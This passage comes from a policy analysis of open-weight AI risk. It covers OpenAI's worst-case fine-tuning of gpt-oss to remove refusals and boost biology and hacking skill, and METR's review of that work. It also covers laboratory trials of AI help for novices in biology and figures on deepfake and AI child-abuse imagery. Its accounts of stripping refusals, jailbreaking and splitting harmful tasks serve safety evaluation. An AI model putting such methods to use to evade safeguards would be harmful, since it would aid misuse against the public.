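They then tried to make the model better at biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser, since earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing raised scores on biology tests. They also gave it expert data, including laboratory protocols with errors that o3 had inserted for the model to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked in a terminal with standard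 security tools and could search the web, though the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions.

Finally, the researchers compared the fine-tuned models with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The comparison also included the closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals.

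### Biology

The table summarises the four main biology tests. The expert scores come from people with doctorates in relevant fields.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | higher | lower | level with all three |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up (multiple choice) | 80% | lower | one point higher | level with Kimi K2 |
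| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | lower | lower | slightly above R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | lower | lower | significantly higher than all three |

The 80% figure is the experts' score when the researchers took their most common answer to each question. A strong individual expert scored 63%, and every model beat that.

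SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also judged gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. On most of the tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The exception is TroubleshootingBench, where even the ordinary gpt-oss did significantly better than its open-weight rivals. Scientists based its questions on procedures that they had used themselves and that were not online, so it is probably the closest of the four tests to the hands-on skill that the 2024 papers suggested might be the real obstacle. But a written test is still very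 different from laboratory work, and every model scored below the 36.4% that marked a strong expert.

Most of the gain from fine-tuning came from removing refusals and improving the model's browsing, and much less came from teaching it biology. Having several copies of the model vote on each answer did not raise scores. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that a wealthy attacker would not get much further than a hobbyist who downloads an uncensored copy and connects it to a search engine. It also means that the hobbyist already has most of the available capability.

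OpenAI had tried to limit the model's hazardous knowledge by filtering dangerous material out of the training data and halving the share of several biology datasets. The results do not show much benefit. The closed o4-mini, whose biology data was not reduced in this way, did about as well on the same biology tests after equivalent anti-refusal training. OpenAI's reduction was much milder than removing a whole scientific field, which Casper and colleagues later found to be the more durable kind of filtering. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might gain something by training the model on the documents OpenAI had removed, which they did not test.

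### Hacking

Malicious fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it scored 3 points below o3. In five simulated networks that required several steps in sequence, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

Removing refusals and letting the model browse the web had helped in biology but did little for hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking exercises. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Its failures were mostly general, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. Developers' ordinary training works on those weaknesses, so later models would probably lose them even if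 no one trained them to hack.

An attacker could also just try many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with a formula for the percentage of challenges solved at least once in *k* attempts:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how much each new attempt adds. If α is 1, attempts are independent. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes and extra attempts help less. The fitted curve reached 75% of the professional challenges at 367 attempts.

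Whether 367 attempts is a lot depends on the target. Someone attacking a live system would probably set off alarms long before then. Someone searching a copy of open-source code for flaws can fail in private as often as their budget allows, and the researchers said that well-resourced attackers might find it feasible. Kapoor and colleagues had judged the added risk from this second kind of misuse to be low. The study shows that low scores on a single attempt give limited protection against it, but does not overturn their judgment, since capture-the-flag puzzles are easier than finding new flaws in real software.

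### Which way the comparisons lean

OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss, not the rival models in the comparison. It also gave gpt-oss a browser, while Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and the standard R1-0528 had none. To narrow the gap, the researchers added Perplexity's Deep Research, a product apparently built on R1 with browsing. They wrote that they were underestimating the rivals' worst-case capabilities.

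This bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous, relative to its rivals, than it probably is. OpenAI found little added risk despite the bias, which makes the finding more convincing. If the researchers had fine-tuned Kimi K2 in the same way, it might have matched or beaten gpt-oss on more of the tests.

If rival models were stronger than they looked, open-weight models as a group were closer to the High level than anyone had measured. OpenAI's training methods for this purpose are better than most attackers', but nobody published results from using similar methods on the models in OpenAI's baseline.

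The comparison with o3, by contrast, tends to understate marginal risk. OpenAI used the version of o3 without refusals as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the closed model or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. In the formula used earlier for R1, where a release adds roughly (p_open − p_closed) × H, this sets p_closed at 1, as if o3's refusals, monitoring and account bans had no effect. This is a fair way to test whether gpt-oss was more capable than o3, but it can't show how much an attacker gains from a model that nobody monitors, which is the main difference between an open release and a closed one.

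For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. The researchers reasoned that even the best released models were well below High, so an absolute comparison was enough. OpenAI therefore did not publish an assessment of whether gpt-oss added to the cyberattack risk from existing open-weight models. US government tests a few weeks later suggest the question was worth asking, because gpt-oss did considerably better on the Cybench hacking exercises than R1-0528, the best DeepSeek model available when gpt-oss was released.

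Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run. R1-0528 needs a server, while gpt-oss-120b runs on one chip, so the number of people who can use two models with the same score can differ greatly. Wallace and colleagues listed ease of use and how often a model makes things up among the factors their comparison left out. A model's errors may count in favour of release, because a novice may not be able to tell which answers are wrong. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

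### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent.

METR (2025) published its own account in October. It had made 17 of the recommendations, 6 of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had implemented 5 of the urgent ones. Some of the changes were substantial. METR had asked for a closer look at ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three of OpenAI's four biology tests. If gpt-oss had beaten them on ProtocolQA, there would have been little evidence left for rating it below High. OpenAI replaced a faulty version of the test that had overstated scores, reran every model on the corrected one, and added training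 data that targeted the same skill.

OpenAI only partly met the sixth urgent request, which was for clear criteria for High. METR wanted to know, for example, which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI first replied that it uses a holistic process, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share what they were or how it had set them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of the tests, but not how far below High either model was. METR described o3 as close to the threshold, which suggests the distance was small.

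OpenAI also declined a reviewer's suggestion to score closed and open-weight models in combination, counting a closed model's refusals as zero, to see how far an open model could fill those gaps. OpenAI replied that this would reveal little because closed models rarely refused the questions in its tests, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. This is true, but it is also a limitation of the tests, because questions that closed models answer cannot show what an attacker gains from a model that answers everything.

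OpenAI would consider only those suggestions from METR that it could implement in 14 business days, and it did not ask METR to assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and let OpenAI review its post before publication. METR said this did not change its conclusions, though it removed one reference to an early draft of the study at OpenAI's request. The threat model excluded some realistic cases, such as a biology company that retrains gpt-oss extensively for good reasons and publishes the result, which others could then misuse.

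Özcan and colleagues complained that OpenAI had relied on a "moving target", tied to its own internal framework and without outside oversight. Outsiders did review the method and changed it, but none of them could have stopped the release.

The baseline changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the work. OpenAI added them, and they became its main evidence that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had launched on its original schedule, the answer to its second question would probably have been less clear, even though gpt-oss itself did not become any safer in the meantime.

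### How small increases add up

As R1 had already shown, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. The main objection to OpenAI's second question is therefore that a series of small advances can add up to a large one without any release failing the test.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 100 on some measure of dangerous capability. Suppose also that a release passes if it raises the best score by no more than 10%, and that each new release raises it by 5%.

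| Release | Best open-weight score | Rise over the previous best | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.0 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 110.3 | 5% | 10.3% |
| 4 | 121.6 | 5% | 21.6% |
| 6 | 134.0 | 5% | 34.0% |
| 8 | 147.7 | 5% | 47.7% |

All eight releases pass easily, and together they raise the score by about 48%. In general, *n* releases that each raise the score by a proportion *g* raise it by (1 + g)ⁿ − 1 in total. If every developer used the full 10% rise allowed, eight releases would more than double the score.

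These numbers are invented, and a score doesn't measure harm directly. A 48% rise might make no difference if the model still couldn't do the hard part of an attack, while a 5% rise might matter a great deal if it made that part possible. But small increases can add up in this way, and measurement error makes the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues reported that some of their tests had margins of error several points wide. A 5% step could easily fall within such a margin, so each developer could honestly report no significant difference from existing models.

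Actual steps have sometimes been larger. In the US government's results, the best open-weight score on Cybench roughly tripled in two steps between R1 in January 2025 and gpt-oss in August.

OpenAI's researchers wrote that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could otherwise push open-weight models to High or beyond without any clear jump. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, contains a similar warning and recommends that developers periodically review whether the accumulated gains call for a different release threshold.

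I think the marginal test is still the right one for a single developer making a single decision. But it can't limit what developers do collectively, because each can pass it by pointing to the others' models. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss in August 2025, someone with bad intentions could have downloaded Kimi K2, so withholding it would have prevented very little. Moonshot AI could make the same argument about gpt-oss when preparing its next model, and each company would be right because the other had already released something.

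### Fixed baselines, absolute limits and defences

The simplest solution is to keep the baseline fixed. In the example, a developer who measured every release against the original score of 100 would pass the first model and fail the second, which scores 110.3. The 2024 framework, read literally, is close to this because its baseline excludes open-weight models. OpenAI's version includes the latest open-weight models in the baseline, which lets small increases accumulate.

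A fixed baseline becomes less realistic every year, however. A developer who released a copy of a three-year-old model would fail the test, even though withholding it would protect nobody because anyone could already download an equivalent. The choice of starting date can also determine the result. On Cybench, gpt-oss scored 33 points above R1 but only 14 points above R1-0528.

An absolute limit avoids the choice of date because it depends on what the model can do, not on what others have released. If the limit in the example were 130, the sixth release would fail at 134. OpenAI applied a limit of this sort when it asked whether gpt-oss could reach High, so the cumulative objection doesn't count strongly against the gpt-oss decision itself.

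METR's complaint shows one weakness of this approach, which is that it is hard to hold a developer to a limit only the developer knows. The definition of High in biology is also partly relative, because it refers to help that novices would not otherwise have, and novices already have more help as open-weight models improve. Unless a developer fixes what "otherwise" includes, the limit can move with that baseline. And once one company has released a model past the limit, other companies protect less by staying under it.

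Concordia AI and Z.AI propose three risk zones for open-weight models. A model is in the green zone, and its developer can publish the weights, if the risk is broadly acceptable even after others have modified the model for harm. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, and in the red zone it suspends release. They also argue that risk thresholds should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. OpenAI's method fits the green-zone condition well because OpenAI tested a modified version of gpt-oss, but it applied the same High threshold that it uses for its closed products.

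The third approach counts what defenders have done in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues had made the ease of defence one of their six steps, and Concordia AI and Z.AI treat society's ability to absorb harm as part of the threshold, so the same model could be acceptable in one year and not in another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that between one release and the next, defenders cut the harm a given level of capability can do by a proportion *d*. After *n* releases, the total change in risk is

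((1 + g)(1 − d))ⁿ − 1

With *g* and *d* both at 5%, risk falls by about 2% over eight releases. With *d* at 2%, it rises by about 26%. The 48% rise in the example happens only if defences don't improve, and they have improved in fields such as software security.

Nobody measures *d*, and it differs between harms. A software company can send out a fix in days, while stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which Özcan and colleagues recommended, requires many suppliers to change how they work. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the policy options for open-weight models, recommends investing in resilience alongside safeguards and regulation, and describes open-weight models as catching up with closed ones in only a few months. If that pace is right, defenders have a few months after a closed model appears to prepare for its open-weight equal. A developer who wants to rely on new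 defences should be able to name them and say which misuse they stop, because general optimism about resilience would justify almost any release.

None of the three approaches works well alone, but they can be combined. An absolute limit with published criteria seems to me the most useful, because outsiders can check it and it doesn't weaken with each competitor's release. Marginal comparisons would then help with decisions below the limit, where OpenAI's use of them was reasonable.

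### RAND's review of 37 model families

All of these approaches need somebody to test open-weight models in a way that suits open release, and most developers don't. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated the open-weight models they released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. RAND published it on 4 May 2026, and Casper was one of its four authors.

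The reviewers argued that existing evaluation practice had developed around closed models and did not account for the distinct risks of open ones. They proposed four criteria, PE1 to PE4, for what they call proportional evaluation, and checked 37 model families against them. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

A low score on this review does not show that a model is dangerous. The criteria are the reviewers' own proposal, and developers had released the models before RAND published them. Some families may also be so far behind the frontier that heavy testing would waste money, and Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend only light measures for such models. But the review period includes more than a year in which open-weight models came close to the best closed ones on many tests, and OpenAI's worked example of worst-case testing was public for the last nine months of that period.

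A developer can only measure its model's marginal risk if it knows what existing models can do, including after someone has fine-tuned them for harm. OpenAI had to run its rivals' models itself, and said that it lacked the capacity to fine-tune each one. Özcan and colleagues noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable evaluations. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues criticised people who warned about open-weight models for failing to measure marginal risk. By 2026 the criticism applied at least as well to the companies releasing the models, which were much better placed to measure it.

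MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration's new voluntary pre-release safety review apparently left out open-weight models. That would exempt the Chinese models that many American companies use, as well as those from American developers such as Meta and the start-up Reflection AI. Few details of the programme were public, so the exclusion may have been narrower than it appeared. If MacCarthy was right, the review covered closed models, which their developers can still withdraw after release, but not open-weight models.

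## The laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology

OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss measured what the model could write. Making a pathogen also requires laboratory work, and Kapoor and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that the stronger defences might be at that stage. There was little public evidence on how much language models help with that work until February 2026, when researchers published a trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks in a laboratory, half of them with language models.

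### The two studies behind the 2024 position

Before that trial, the case that language models added little in biology rested mainly on two studies of people working on paper. Kapoor and colleagues cited both.

RAND, an American policy research institute, ran the first such study in the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 main teams of three researchers, who played groups planning an attack in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model. RAND did not name the two models it used. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Eight experts in biology or security then scored the written plans for feasibility from 1 to 9.

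Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues estimated that their sample could detect a difference of about one point, which is large when the average is 3.5. They would have needed ten times as many teams to detect the observed difference of 0.22. No team's plan reached the range the scorers called satisfactory.

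The models' refusals also affected the result. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. RAND did not test any model without guardrails, so the study provides little evidence about open-weight models with their refusals removed. RAND did add a team of jailbreaking specialists, whose plan scored highest, at 5.24. But the researchers attributed that score to the team's careful reading of published papers, and the plan did not go through a round of review that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

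The second study is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. Everyone answered five research questions about stages in making a biological threat. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

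Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI compared many outcomes, which makes chance findings more likely, so it used a stricter threshold for statistical significance, which neither gain met. According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had looked only at total accuracy. With 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects.

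Kapoor and colleagues accurately cited this as a finding of no significant increase. But OpenAI interpreted the results as a sign that GPT-4 might help experts find such information. It also argued that ordinary significance tests suit this problem badly because they guard against false alarms, while in safety work missing a danger is worse.

OpenAI's design can't show whether the experts gained more because they knew more biology or because they had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and lost time trying to get round its safeguards. Open release would matter more if the missing refusals produced the larger gain, because an unrestricted open-weight model would then offer something GPT-4's customers could not easily get.

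### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested AI help for novices in the laboratory rather than on paper. Their organisation, Active Site, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

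The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers registered their main comparison in advance so they could not pick a more striking one later.

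The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus that does not cause disease, and measuring an amount of RNA. Together, these tasks imitate the stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and chose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

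Participants with AI access could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI models such as o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 was added on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. All of these models are closed, and the researchers blocked other companies' models, so nobody used an open-weight one.

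The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, helped pay for the trial, and staff from several of those companies helped design it. The companies had an interest in a reassuring result. But the funders had no authority over the design, and blind scoring and advance registration made it hard for anyone to influence the outcome.

### What the novices achieved

The main measure was whether a person completed all three middle tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so, as did five of the 76 without them.

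| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| All three core tasks, pooled estimate | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row covers nine successes, four in the model group and five in the other, so one more in the model group would have made them equal. It mainly shows that the work was very hard for beginners, with or without AI.

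The difference between the groups was clearer in cell culture, where the model group did better, though the result fell just short of significance among all participants (p = 0.059). It was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers broke the tasks other than pipetting into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed the step. The models seem to have helped people get started and get further, even though few finished.

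Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates than they observed. They chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Given the internet group's observed success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result if the model doubled a novice's odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if it tripled them.

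### How large the benefit could be

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They did this after the trial, so the result is better treated as an estimate than as a test. By this estimate, a novice with a language model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice with only the internet. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62.

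If 10 in 100 novices would complete a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that 14 would complete it with a language model. The interval runs from 7, which would mean the model hinders novices, to 26. A fivefold or tenfold effect on the average novice is therefore very unlikely. This matters because some warnings about chatbots and pandemics had implied effects that large.

The trial does not rule out a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues reported an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. If the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which reproduces that figure closely, the probability that language models at least double the success rate is about 13%. A risk manager would not ignore that probability, but it is not evidence of a demonstrated danger.

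A much larger trial could narrow the range, but it would be hard to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting the pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks at the usual significance level, starting from a 6.6% success rate, researchers would need roughly 2,500 people in each group. Measuring progress step by step, as Hong and colleagues did, is an easier way to learn more from the same number of people.

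An attacker would also start with a far lower chance of success than the trial's participants, who had a working laboratory and did not need to obtain materials, set up equipment or join the separate tasks into one project. Multiplying a very small chance by the trial's ratio of 1.4 still gives a very small chance. However, the danger comes from the rare person who is capable and persistent, and the trial had too few successes on the harder tasks to show whether models help such people more than average.

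These results partly support the 2024 claim about biology. The models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. But the data lean towards a modest benefit, so they do not justify the claim that the models add no significant help.

### Wrong advice or missing skill

Whether this result will last depends on why the models helped so little. The obstacle may have been tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily get from text. If so, better chatbots would change little. Or the models may have given bad advice, which developers can fix.

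Participants' reports offer some evidence that tacit knowledge mattered. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, presumably because a video shows how a technique looks. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model users came to think the models had helped them less, while the other group became more convinced that models would have helped them. Heavier users of the models did no better at cell culture than lighter users.

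The cloning results suggest the opposite. That task depended on knowing which DNA fragments and chemicals to pick, and Hong and colleagues found that the models often got the sequences and materials wrong. Participants with access to models asked for supplies sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a review of the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the advice was frequently incorrect and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, including the correct fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. If they are right, the trial's result reflected a temporary weakness in the models as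 well as a lasting difficulty of laboratory work. But they assessed only the accuracy of the advice, and novices with correct advice can still make mistakes in the lab, such as contaminating the cells.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, published by SecureBio a week earlier, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that people should not count on inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial's internet-only group supports this for one skill. More than half of those beginners learned to grow human cells without AI or a teacher, although specialists had expected the task to be hard for anyone without a mentor. But only 6.6% of the group finished the whole core sequence, so the barrier was lower than expected for growing cells and higher for other tasks. A language model also has less to add when beginners can learn a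 technique from the web.

Later studies of large language models (LLMs) have mostly tested something other than bench work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had its novices work at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, and 47 with a scientific background and programming experience did longer coding tasks. One of the study's eight sets of tasks was the Virology Capabilities Test, which Hong and colleagues had used in choosing the models for their own trial. That trial had cast doubt on the practical value of doing well on such tests.

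OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. It is useful because many beginners get stuck interpreting failed experiments, but it involves no human participants. No trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to have followed Active Site's, and researchers were still reanalysing the transcripts from that trial more than a year after it ended.

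The trial's biggest gap is that it doesn't show how much AI would help trained users, such as a disaffected microbiologist. Hong and colleagues suggested that experts may get more from these models because they can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, and cited work in which AI systems had sped up trained researchers. OpenAI's 2024 numbers are consistent with that. An expert also starts with a better chance of success, so the same relative improvement produces a larger absolute gain. For example, multiplying the chance of success by 1.4 adds 16 percentage points if it starts at 40%, but 2 if it starts at 5%.

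### What the trial says about open release

The trial compared language models with the internet, which is one of the two baselines in the 2024 framework. It had no group using an open-weight model, so it can't show how much open release adds to what closed models already provide.

The trial does help with part of that question, because the vendors' models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. The model group is therefore a fair stand-in for people using an equally able model that nobody supervises. Hong and colleagues estimated H, the value of a model's full help in the formula used earlier for R1, which the tests of R1 had barely measured.

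For the open-weight models of that summer, H was probably no higher. Even after OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss to be dangerous, the model scored below o3 on most biology tests, and the participants could use o3, among other models.

### How developers' thresholds moved the baseline

The closed models with which open-weight models are compared changed while the trial was running. In May 2025 Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having High capability in biology.

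Both companies described the step as a precaution. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed its threshold, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Opus 4 was available to the trial's model group from the first day, and the group's gains were modest. Anthropic had said in its system card for Opus 4 that an uplift of about 5 times in its own trial on acquiring bioweapons would indicate significant additional risk, and that about 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Active Site's entire interval for a typical task lies below 2.8 times. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's precaution, because Anthropic's trial was about acquiring a weapon, while Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials. Anthropic's figures were also not an agreed standard. OpenAI had said in 2024 that nobody knew what size of increase would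 be dangerous, and two years later Hong and colleagues still found no consensus.

Both companies added automated screening for dangerous biology on top of the refusals they train into their models, and both can close accounts. An ordinary customer of a closed model therefore got less help with dangerous work than the trial's participants could have got, while anyone using an open-weight copy without refusals faced none of these restrictions.

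A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much this matters. In this example, 10 in 100 novices complete the task with the internet alone, and the open-weight model always helps and is as capable as its closed rival. The table gives the additional successes per 100 novices from publishing the weights.

| Chance that the closed model helps | If models raise success 1.42 times | If models raise success 2.62 times |
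|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 13.0 |

Publishing an equally capable open-weight model adds little when closed models already help almost everyone. If closed developers tighten their safeguards, publishing the same model adds four times as much. If the true effect were at the low end of the trial's interval, the models would hinder people, and publishing the weights would add nothing however strict those safeguards were.

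Closed developers can also choose whom to help, but only while they control who uses their models. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets out a plan to give qualified defenders wider access to the company's models while strengthening safeguards as the models become more capable. The same control lets developers catch some suspicious users. A Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis, published by enikos.gr, reports that Anthropic blocked several attempts by people who might have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons, and that some suspicious requests appeared to come from state laboratories. In the same article, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, said that chatbots' net effect on biological risk had so far been fairly small, but that this could change with models built specifically for biological research.

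All of this protection depends on people being unable to download an equally capable open-weight model. Meta's 2026 comparison, in which an open-weight model matched or beat the closed Muse Spark on two of three measures, suggests that this condition was already weakening. Meta used written tests, so its scores are open to the same doubt that the trial raised about other benchmarks. But if Meta interpreted them correctly, someone whom Muse Spark refused could get comparable help from an open-weight model. The estimate of how useful that help is still comes from models that were more than a year old by the autumn of 2026.

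## Image and voice generators, sexual imagery and scams

With image generators, the picture itself does the harm, whereas a novice in the biology trial still had to turn a chatbot's advice into laboratory work. That difference helps explain why Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding to be low in 2024 but called the risk from open image models considerable. Their own reasons were that users could fine-tune an open-weight model to depict a particular person, many such models ran on a phone or laptop, and nobody could withdraw the copies in circulation.

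### Models of particular people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) analysed the metadata of models on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and identified almost 35,000 tuned to depict an identifiable person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of the models, and the people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

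Most of these models are small add-on files that change how an existing open model behaves. Making one takes a few photographs and a good home computer. Once someone shares the file, others can use it without repeating the work. The average model in Hawkins's count had more than 400 downloads.

Download counts don't measure how many images people made, though, because one user may make thousands and another none. Many of the 35,000 models signalled a sexual purpose, but some did not, so the number made for sexual abuse is lower. The total number of person-specific models is higher than 35,000, because that count leaves out files that people exchange privately.

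Neither error much affects the comparison with closed models. The developer of a closed model can let customers tune it on photographs, but keeps the tuned model on its own servers and can delete it. Open weights let strangers share a model of a particular woman. On this evidence, the 2024 finding was right about how the added risk arises.

### Counting AI-generated child abuse images

The longest series of figures on child sexual abuse material comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for such material and gets it removed. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The rise of more than 26,000% made headlines, but it reflects how rare such videos were in 2024 more than the overall amount of material.

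IWF also publishes counts of webpages and of reports, and one report can cover many images. The table combines figures from several IWF releases with a half-year count that the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) took from The Guardian. The 2024 figures marked "about" are calculated from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which put the 2025 total 14% above the 2024 total.

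| Realistic AI material found by IWF | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | not published |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | not published |
| Still images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | not published |

Reports rose by 154% in 2025, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), while the number of images and videos rose by only 14%. Still images seem to have fallen by about a third as videos rose sharply. The 2026 headline that six months had produced more images than all of 2025 is therefore a comparison with a low year. Even so, 6,310 images in half a year is a much faster rate than in 2024.

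The count probably misses some of the growth, because analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata shows that it is, and they can no longer reliably tell by looking. As the models improve, analysts will record more synthetic images as photographs. The count also depends on where the IWF looks, since its analysts search for material as well as responding to public reports. The IWF campaigns for stricter laws, so it has reason to lead with the most alarming comparison, though it also states that AI material is still a small share of what it finds.

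The growth in video, from 13 to 3,443, is the firmest result because it is too large for any plausible change in counting to explain. The Japan Times (2025) reported that IWF had found 1,286 videos in the first half of 2025, which leaves 2,157 for the second half. IWF put 65% of the year's AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it assessed. According to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), the videos often included real and recognisable victims.

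Open video models may have caused the jump, but the available evidence doesn't settle it. Tencent and Alibaba published the weights of capable video generators in December 2024 and February 2025, just before the numbers rose. The technology site 404 Media reported that users were sharing pornographic adaptations of Alibaba's model almost immediately. But closed video generators improved over the same months, and IWF withholds the names of the models offenders use, so its figures cannot be divided between open and closed tools.

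### Why offenders prefer open models

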